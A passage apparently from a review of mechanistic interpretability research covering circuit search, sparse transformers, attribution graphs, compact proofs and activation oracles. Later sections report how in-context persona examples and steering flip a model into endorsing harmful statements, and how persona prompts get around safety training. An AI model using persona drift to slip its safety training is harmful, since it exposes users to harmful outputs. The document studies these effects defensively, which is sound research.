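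Every instruction here has a fixed meaning. The slot r1 holds something different after each of the first, third, fourth and fifth lines, but a reader can tell what it holds from the line number. If a program had 100 million such instructions, one person spending ten seconds on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 139 years just to work out what each one does. So the fact that a system is hard to read is not, by itself, evidence that its parts change their meaning.

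Dense interaction is a separate problem. Each instruction in the fragment uses at most two numbers, while a neuron in an ordinary transformer's feed-forward layers can take input from every entry of an activation vector, which often has thousands. A program in which every line depended on thousands of variables would also be very hard to check, even if each variable kept its meaning. The earlier truth code, y = t × s, is small and its parts interact simply, but the meaning of y depends on s.

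### How hard it is to find the relevant parts

A reader could avoid some of these problems by looking only at the parts that matter for one behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how much computation this can require. They used multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of the kind that transformers contain as feed-forward components, and defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons with the connections between them. They considered two problems:

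- finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input
- finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output on every possible input

Both are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists accept, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

One of the proofs turns a known hard problem into a search for a circuit. The known problem is to decide whether a party includes k guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues convert the party into a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of size

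$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

exactly when there are k such guests. For a party of five guests with six acquainted pairs, the network has 13 neurons. It has a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons only if three of the guests all know one another. A fast general method for finding small circuits would therefore also be a fast method for the party problem.

In this construction, each neuron except the extra two corresponds to a particular guest or pair of guests, so the difficulty doesn't come from meanings that change with context. Another proof builds its network from logic gates. A symbolic system could contain the same hard cases, so these theorems give little reason to expect it to be easier to search.

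Finding a circuit is still hard when the search is limited to small ones. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 2 × 10³⁹ subsets of 12. Assuming a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problems remain intractable in general even with limits on the circuit's size, the width of the network's layers and the size of its weights. They also ruled out fast methods that can get as close as one likes to the smallest circuit size, or that always come within a fixed number of neurons of it. These theorems do not exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary.

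The results cover all possible networks, including ones that no training procedure would produce. A restricted class of cases can be much easier. Suppose a party has 1,000 guests and nobody knows more than four others. The largest group of mutual acquaintances then consists of one guest and a subset of that guest's acquaintances. Each guest has at most 16 such subsets, so 16,000 checks are enough. Adolfi and colleagues also proved, under further conjectures, that every fast method fails to give the right answer in more than a small number of cases. But trained networks could be among the cases that a fast method gets right, or among cases that a method can recognise by their structure. They recommend looking for methods that use such structure or restrict the network's design.

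In practice, researchers use approximate searches, and a circuit with a few unnecessary neurons may still be a good explanation. However, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a search finds can depend heavily on the chosen measure of performance and on the threshold for keeping a connection.

### Training a network to have few connections

One way to restrict a network's design is to limit its connections. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

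The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its average value. A node was as small as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about as well.

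The clearest example decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and so detects that a mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head at the end of the string uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the other neuron. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

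A programmer could write the same procedure in a few lines. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so a researcher might have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

Another circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The following table uses invented numbers, with a signal of 1 for an open bracket, 0 for any other token, and a threshold of 0.15.

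| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket | yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets | yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket | no |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets | no |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism led to correct predictions about new inputs, which is the kind of understanding Sharkey and colleagues asked for.

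The averaged signal is also a small example of context-dependent meaning. A value of 0.05 represents two open brackets in a text of 40 tokens but only one in a text of 20. The model applies the same threshold whatever the text's length, so it makes mistakes that a person who knows the length can avoid by multiplying the value by it.

These were favourable examples, since Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks for closer study because their circuits looked simple. They spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

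Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still difficult.

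Gao and colleagues do not expect to train leading models this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

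### When the small circuit is not the model's own

A small circuit that does a task well may not do it the way the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main finding about circuit size on models trained on stories, then tested the search method on a nonsense task. After a text such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

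Removing nodes can also change what the remaining ones respond to. One node was positive for male names in the full model, but in the reduced model it was negative for female names. A researcher who labelled the node from the reduced model would misdescribe its role in the full model.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the examples used in the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Many of the circuits that the search found used the second method. The full model was not simply doing this, because it still chose correctly in 81 per cent of cases when both names had the same gender.

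Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, not that sparse training has failed. The study removed nodes by setting their values to zero instead of their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. A commenter suggested letting an opponent choose which unneeded nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works no matter which ones are missing.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model, rather than searching for circuits, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe those places, and the researchers tested the best rule on new text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed.

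| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule, though some of them may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express.

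One weight from the string-closing circuit directly tests premise 1. It makes the model less likely to close a string too early. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.75 is a pass, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. The weight's role depends on context, but a short rule can describe it, so the weight meets premise 1's standard.

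Another approach limits how many neurons are active instead of how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active could contribute at each token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction loss, and 50 per cent for guessing.

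The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights, but it was measured in a very small model, and the method leaves the attention heads dense. Korznikov and colleagues also found an 11-neuron circuit that explains why the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". They found it by setting the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply here too.

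### Are capable systems too complex for mechanisms?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that work of this kind can succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence each other through weak, nonlinear connections. On this view, researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in a network, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule and psychologists explain behaviour without going neuron by neuron.

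Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the poor track record of attempts to explain models. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the circuit's parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

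The compression argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but programmers don't work from a one-paragraph explanation of an operating system either. They read the part they need and rely on the other parts to work as described. A terabyte-sized explanation could be useful in the same way if people could check its pieces separately. The weather comparison also allows for mechanisms above the level of molecules, since air pressure and temperature are variables with stable meanings. In networks, the subjects and objects that McCoy and colleagues edited in GPT-OSS's vectors are candidates for such variables.

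The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. The circuits in Drori's pronoun test looked correct until both names had the same gender. Gao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

A symbolic system as capable as a neural network would also be difficult to read in full. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. Matching a network at this task would presumably take a very large number of rules and exceptions. If the rules had stable meanings and few interactions, an engineer could look up the one that caused a particular mistake. But reading all of them to find the next mistake could still take too long to be practical.

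## Explanations that hold for one input or a limited range of inputs

Researchers who cannot read a whole network can still study how it produced one particular answer. This is easier because everything that depends on context has a single value for a given input, and they can record it. For example, the truth code y = t × s has no fixed meaning across texts, but a researcher who knows that a text is a news report, where s is +1, can read y as t.

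Attribution graphs apply this idea to language models. Each one is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token of its output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build them.

### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, but it learns to predict the feed-forward networks' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

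The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between its output and the real one. They also record the weight each attention head puts on each position and treat those weights as constants. The corrected substitute then exactly matches the original model's output on that prompt.

Once the attention weights and the rescaling between layers are fixed, the direct effects of features on one another are linear. The effect of an active feature s on a later feature t is

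$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of s, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to t is the sum of all such effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and affects a "Texas" feature through one attention head. The connection would have a strength of 0.5 if the head put all its attention weight on the word "Dallas". On this prompt it puts 0.8 of its weight on that word, so the effect is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. On another prompt it might put only 0.1 on the word, and the same activity would have an effect of 0.15. The connection between two features can therefore be strong in one graph and almost absent in another.

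A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the nodes that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

Finally, they check the graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

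### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for the prompt `calc: 36+59=` has separate paths for the answer's last digit and its approximate size. The table lists the main features on each path.

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| One number to add | ends in 9 | near 57 |
| Both numbers | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | one near 36, the other near 60 |
| Sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

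Only 95 is within five of 92 and ends in 5, so two incomplete results together give the exact answer. The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

The middle row is necessary because of how features work. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect that two numbers add up to 5, with a separate contribution from each number. Its total inputs would obey

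$$\text{input}(1+4) + \text{input}(2+3) = \text{input}(1+3) + \text{input}(2+4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must pass it too, and the feature is wrong. A linear probe fails on the truth code for the same reason. The model avoids the problem with features that each detect one kind of pair, such as a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features.

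Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the path for the last digit but left the approximate size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

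When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the prompt that asked for the sum contained the same two-path features as before. The school method correctly predicts the answer, but it is not even an approximate description of the process in Smolensky's sense, because it includes steps that the graph does not contain.

### The same addition features in other texts

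Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums.

| Text | Ends in 6 | Ends in 9 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `36+59=` | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Table of astronomical measurements | start at minute 6 | duration of about 39 minutes | end at minute 45 |
| Citation of the journal *Polymer* | volume 36 | 1959, the year before the journal's founding | published in 1995 |

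Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the citation's predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the same addition step for dates.

The result of an addition can also have different uses. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", which would be wrong. Other features detect that the expression contains a multiplication, and together they lead the model to use 9 as an intermediate result and answer 27. The label "4 + 5" is correct whether or not a multiplication follows, but a reader has to see what the later features do to know whether 9 is the answer or a step towards it.

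Similarly, one part of a program may use an addition function for dates and another for prices. The program's text shows where each result goes. Lindsey and colleagues could trace where the model used the result for individual prompts, but they don't explain how the model detects that a citation or a table requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

When a feature has a broad meaning, its label can be right everywhere and still leave out which part of that meaning the model is using. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph responds to the law and government of Texas. Only its connection with Texas matters for naming the capital, but its connection with law might matter in another prompt.

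Features for addition are unusually easy to label, because Ameisen and colleagues could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they relied on example texts alone, they still mislabelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't list every possible case for a feature that influences whether a model refuses a request.

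### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these describe only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures come from error terms, which affect later features but whose own causes the graph does not show. When a request to write malware had scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The errors also matter for ordinary text. Without corrections for them, the substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, on prompts the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

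Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show the induction circuit that made a head attend there. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless for prompts like this, where the interesting step is the choice of position.

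The corrected substitute may also produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. When the researchers changed a feature in the substitute and made the corresponding change in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over further layers. The transcoder may simplify the model's steps too. In one graph, it combined a long chain of "Copenhagen" features into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but could hide a real interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark".

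In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address the gap left by attention. For a head that attends from one word to another, they split the vectors at both words into contributions from earlier components, along the directions that the head compares. They then remove the most influential contributions until the head's attention weight on the second word falls below a threshold. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, they found that the feed-forward network in layer 17 adds information at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". The head then copies information about Austin to the end of the prompt.

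This method needs no substitute model, but it does not trace what caused a feed-forward network to produce its contribution, which a transcoder helps explain. Descriptions written by a language model distinguished relevant texts from random ones for 63 per cent of contributions in GPT-2 Small but only 31 per cent in the larger Gemma model.

Other groups have made circuit tracing more widely available. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open tools for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, though human experts still derive the final circuit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reduces the task by graphing only the differences in computation between a base model and a version trained to reason. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping of features,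 but the grouping ignores where in the model and the prompt each feature occurs. The study also used only 15 reference graphs, all from one model. These advances save labour but do not show how far any one graph applies beyond its prompt.

### From one prompt to a whole task

A researcher can extend an explanation to more inputs by tracing many prompts, grouping those that seem to share a mechanism, and testing the result on new prompts. This is difficult because a model may use different features to do the same thing each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

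Some connections between features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle a researcher could read them once, for all prompts. But many features have strong connections even though they are never active together, and those connections have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues removed many of these connections by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59. This worked because the researchers restricted the range of inputs.

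How often a mechanism seems to recur depends on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. They measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task.

| Parts of the circuit | Median share that recurs | Effect of removing the recurring parts |
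|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward networks | 88.6% | harms other tasks about as much |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | harms its own task far more |

Large components recur across examples because the model uses them for almost everything, so their recurrence reveals little about any one task. Neurons are more specific to a task, but few of them recur. The circuit found also depends on the search method. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where identical circuits score 1, while one of those methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

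A more direct test is whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. For each of 136 pairs of versions, they found a circuit on each version and tested it on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

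In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Testing only questions about the first object would not have revealed the problem.

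Testing on a mixture of prompts can also hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit using equal numbers of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although circuits found on either task alone scored close to zero or below on the other. Most of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. So a circuit can be faithful across a whole dataset because it contains two mechanisms.

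Rai and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two versions, although they had specified the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

Franco and colleagues found a real difference in how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Jack gave a basketball to", depending on whether the recipient was introduced first or second. In both cases, an attention head copies the recipient's name at the end of the sentence. When the recipient comes second, earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to this mark. When the recipient comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues. In Pythia-160M, the circuits differed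 more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

However, circuits that look different can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a single copying task and varied only how common its tokens were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between token frequencies, and even between repeated searches at the same frequency. But connections found at one frequency also helped at the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

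Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules, and their tests did detect that difference. Their warning applies to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which infers that differently worded prompts trigger different circuits because the important connections differ. It applies less to the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found, because those show differences in what the circuits can do. The two studies agree on copying, since every pair of copying tasks that Rai and colleagues tried transferred in both directions. Changing the particular words often seems to leave a mechanism unchanged, but changing the prompt's structure may alter it.

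The most useful results show where an explanation stops working. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit scored 83 per cent on a measure of how well it works alone on the original sentence pattern, and 81 to 88 per cent on most altered patterns. The exception was the pattern with an adverb added just before the verb. A researcher can therefore use the circuit with some confidence on most of these sentences, but needs to check the ones with the added adverb separately.

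### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Tests on selected inputs cannot rule out failures on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a model to prove that its accuracy over all inputs is at least some value. Running the model on every input would also prove this, without any understanding of the model, but a good explanation should make the proof shorter.

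Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward network, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models put much more attention on larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplied its attention by about 3.4. In the list 5, 2, 9, 4, the 9 would get about 140 times as much attention as the 5.

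| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | no understanding of the model | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Cubic | the model's separate parts and how attention combines numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | also the rule that attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2 million |

Brute force checks all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists and gives the exact accuracy. The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. For 5, 2, 9, 4, it checks simpler lists such as 5, 5, 9, 4 and 2, 2, 9, 4, which keep the largest number and the last one. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the model is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original too. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below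 the exact accuracy.

Sub-cubic proofs replace parts of the model with simpler descriptions and assume the worst case for whatever the descriptions omit, so they are shorter but guarantee less. How much less they guarantee depends on the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for models whose attention more closely followed the simple rule about size. A sub-cubic proof of about the same length that left out one technique for combining the parts guaranteed only 34.9 per cent.

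Measuring an explanation by the length of its proof penalises explanations that perform the network's computation themselves, just as measuring the length of a decoder's description does. A proof based on the lookup map from the theorem about causal abstraction would be no shorter than one that checks every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) likewise counts checking every input as zero understanding. It aims to bound the behaviour of a feed-forward network in time that grows only linearly with the number of parameters and inputs.

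Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two accounts of small networks that learn mathematical operations similar to addition on a clock. For one example network, a proof based on the first account guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, while one based on the second guaranteed 0 per cent. An account that yields a guarantee of zero may still be true but too vague to support a stronger proof. The first account gave a useful guarantee for a majority of the trained networks, but not all.

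Extending such proofs to large models is difficult because small unexplained errors add up. Suppose a model scores the correct answer 5 points above the next best, and 1,000 unexplained terms can each raise or lower this lead by 0.1. If the terms are independent, their total will typically be about 0.1 × √1000, or 3.2, so the correct answer will usually stay ahead. But a proof has to allow for all the terms lowering the lead at once, by a total of 100 points, so it cannot guarantee that the model answers correctly. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer models, where multiplying several simplified matrices gave a worst-case error far larger than the actual error.

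*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies compact proofs to a dictionary of features that spans several layers and bounds its error one layer at a time. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

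## Predicting and describing a model without a step-by-step account

Proofs about a network require a detailed account of its mechanisms, and attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Some kinds of understanding require less, and don't need a label for every part of the network. Researchers have found short rules for how context changes a model's behaviour, trained other models to describe activations in words, and studied the reasoning that models write before they answer.

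### Examples and steering as evidence

A model that normally rejects psychopathic statements may start to endorse them after enough examples in its prompt, and the change can be sudden. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found a formula that predicts when this happens. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make particular statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar questions with the answers a chosen persona would give. They also steered the model by adding a multiple, m, of a vector for the persona to its activations.

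The researchers treated the probability of the persona's answer as the model's degree of belief in the persona. They measured belief in log odds, the logarithm of the probability for something divided by the probability against it. On this scale, Bayes' rule says that separate pieces of evidence simply add up. Their formula is

$$L = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here L is the log odds of the persona's answer, b is their starting value, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. The number γ sets the weight of the examples, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before. The probability of that answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

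The following table uses invented values, with a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Examples | L, no steering | Probability | L, with m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Without steering, the persona's answer becomes the likelier one after 16 examples. With one unit of steering, this takes only 4.

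Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged over five personas, and 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent. A developer could use such a formula to estimate how many harmful examples a model can read before its behaviour changes, without knowing which components are responsible.

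The forecast is good partly because the context varied in few ways. Every example supported the same persona, and the held-out tests used new steering strengths, not new kinds of conversation. The formula also describes averages over many questions, and it fails when steering is very strong. A close fit does not show that the model uses Bayes' rule, since the formula would also fit any other process with a similar S-shaped response.

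The formula also assumes that a unit of steering has the same effect whatever came before. In the chakras conversation, steering towards "Yes" made "No" more likely, so *a* would have to change sign.

### Distance from the usual assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They told three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's answers. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the models' ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. The dot product of an activation with this direction gives the model's position on the axis.

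Another model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position along the axis.

A model's position moderately predicts harmful behaviour. In one test, the first message assigned the model a character and the second asked a harmful question. The model's position during its first reply correlated with its rate of harmful answers to the second message at between 0.39 and 0.52, which explains roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the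 assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The axis is more useful for changing behaviour. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position and corrected any activation that fell below it. For example, if the minimum is 3, an activation at 1 is moved 2 units up the axis, while an activation at 5 stays as it is. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum using the same tests, so the 60 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

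In the truth code y = t × s, a measurement like this could tell a reader which decoder to use, because s determines how to read y. The assistant axis is a plausible candidate for s in real models. Conversations about a model's own consciousness move the model along this axis, and such a conversation also reversed the factuality probe that Lampinen and colleagues tested. Steering a model far from the assistant end often produces a mystical style like that of the chakras script.

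Lu and colleagues did not test truth probes, however, and position on the axis alone may not be enough. The angel and the demon show that one position can correspond to very different behaviour. After the chakras conversation, the probe reversed on questions about chakras but not on general facts, so anyone reading the representations would need a different decoder for each set of questions. The axis could still help if a plain factual question moves the model back towards the assistant end, which is possible because the latest message matters so much. Researchers could test this directly by recording the position and the probe's margin for the same questions across many conversations, then checking whether the position predicts reversals in new ones.

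### Asking a second model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted the original model's activation vectors into the copy's input, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. It had to answer questions about the instructions the original model had received, make yes/no classifications, or identify the words that came before or after the activation.

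The researchers tested the oracles on information that models had learned but that was absent from the prompt. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Other models had learned invented biographies. When one of these models was given only "My name is" and a name, oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of questions about the person correctly, up from about 5 per cent without training. These oracles were copies of the models from before they learned the biographies, so they could not have supplied the answers themselves. The oracles got some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong.

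An activation oracle's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan and asked an oracle which alternatives the model was considering. The oracle answered with the number of eggs laid by two hens. When they asked which number a model was about to produce, the oracle answered "the number 10" for problems with answers as different as 138 and −8369.

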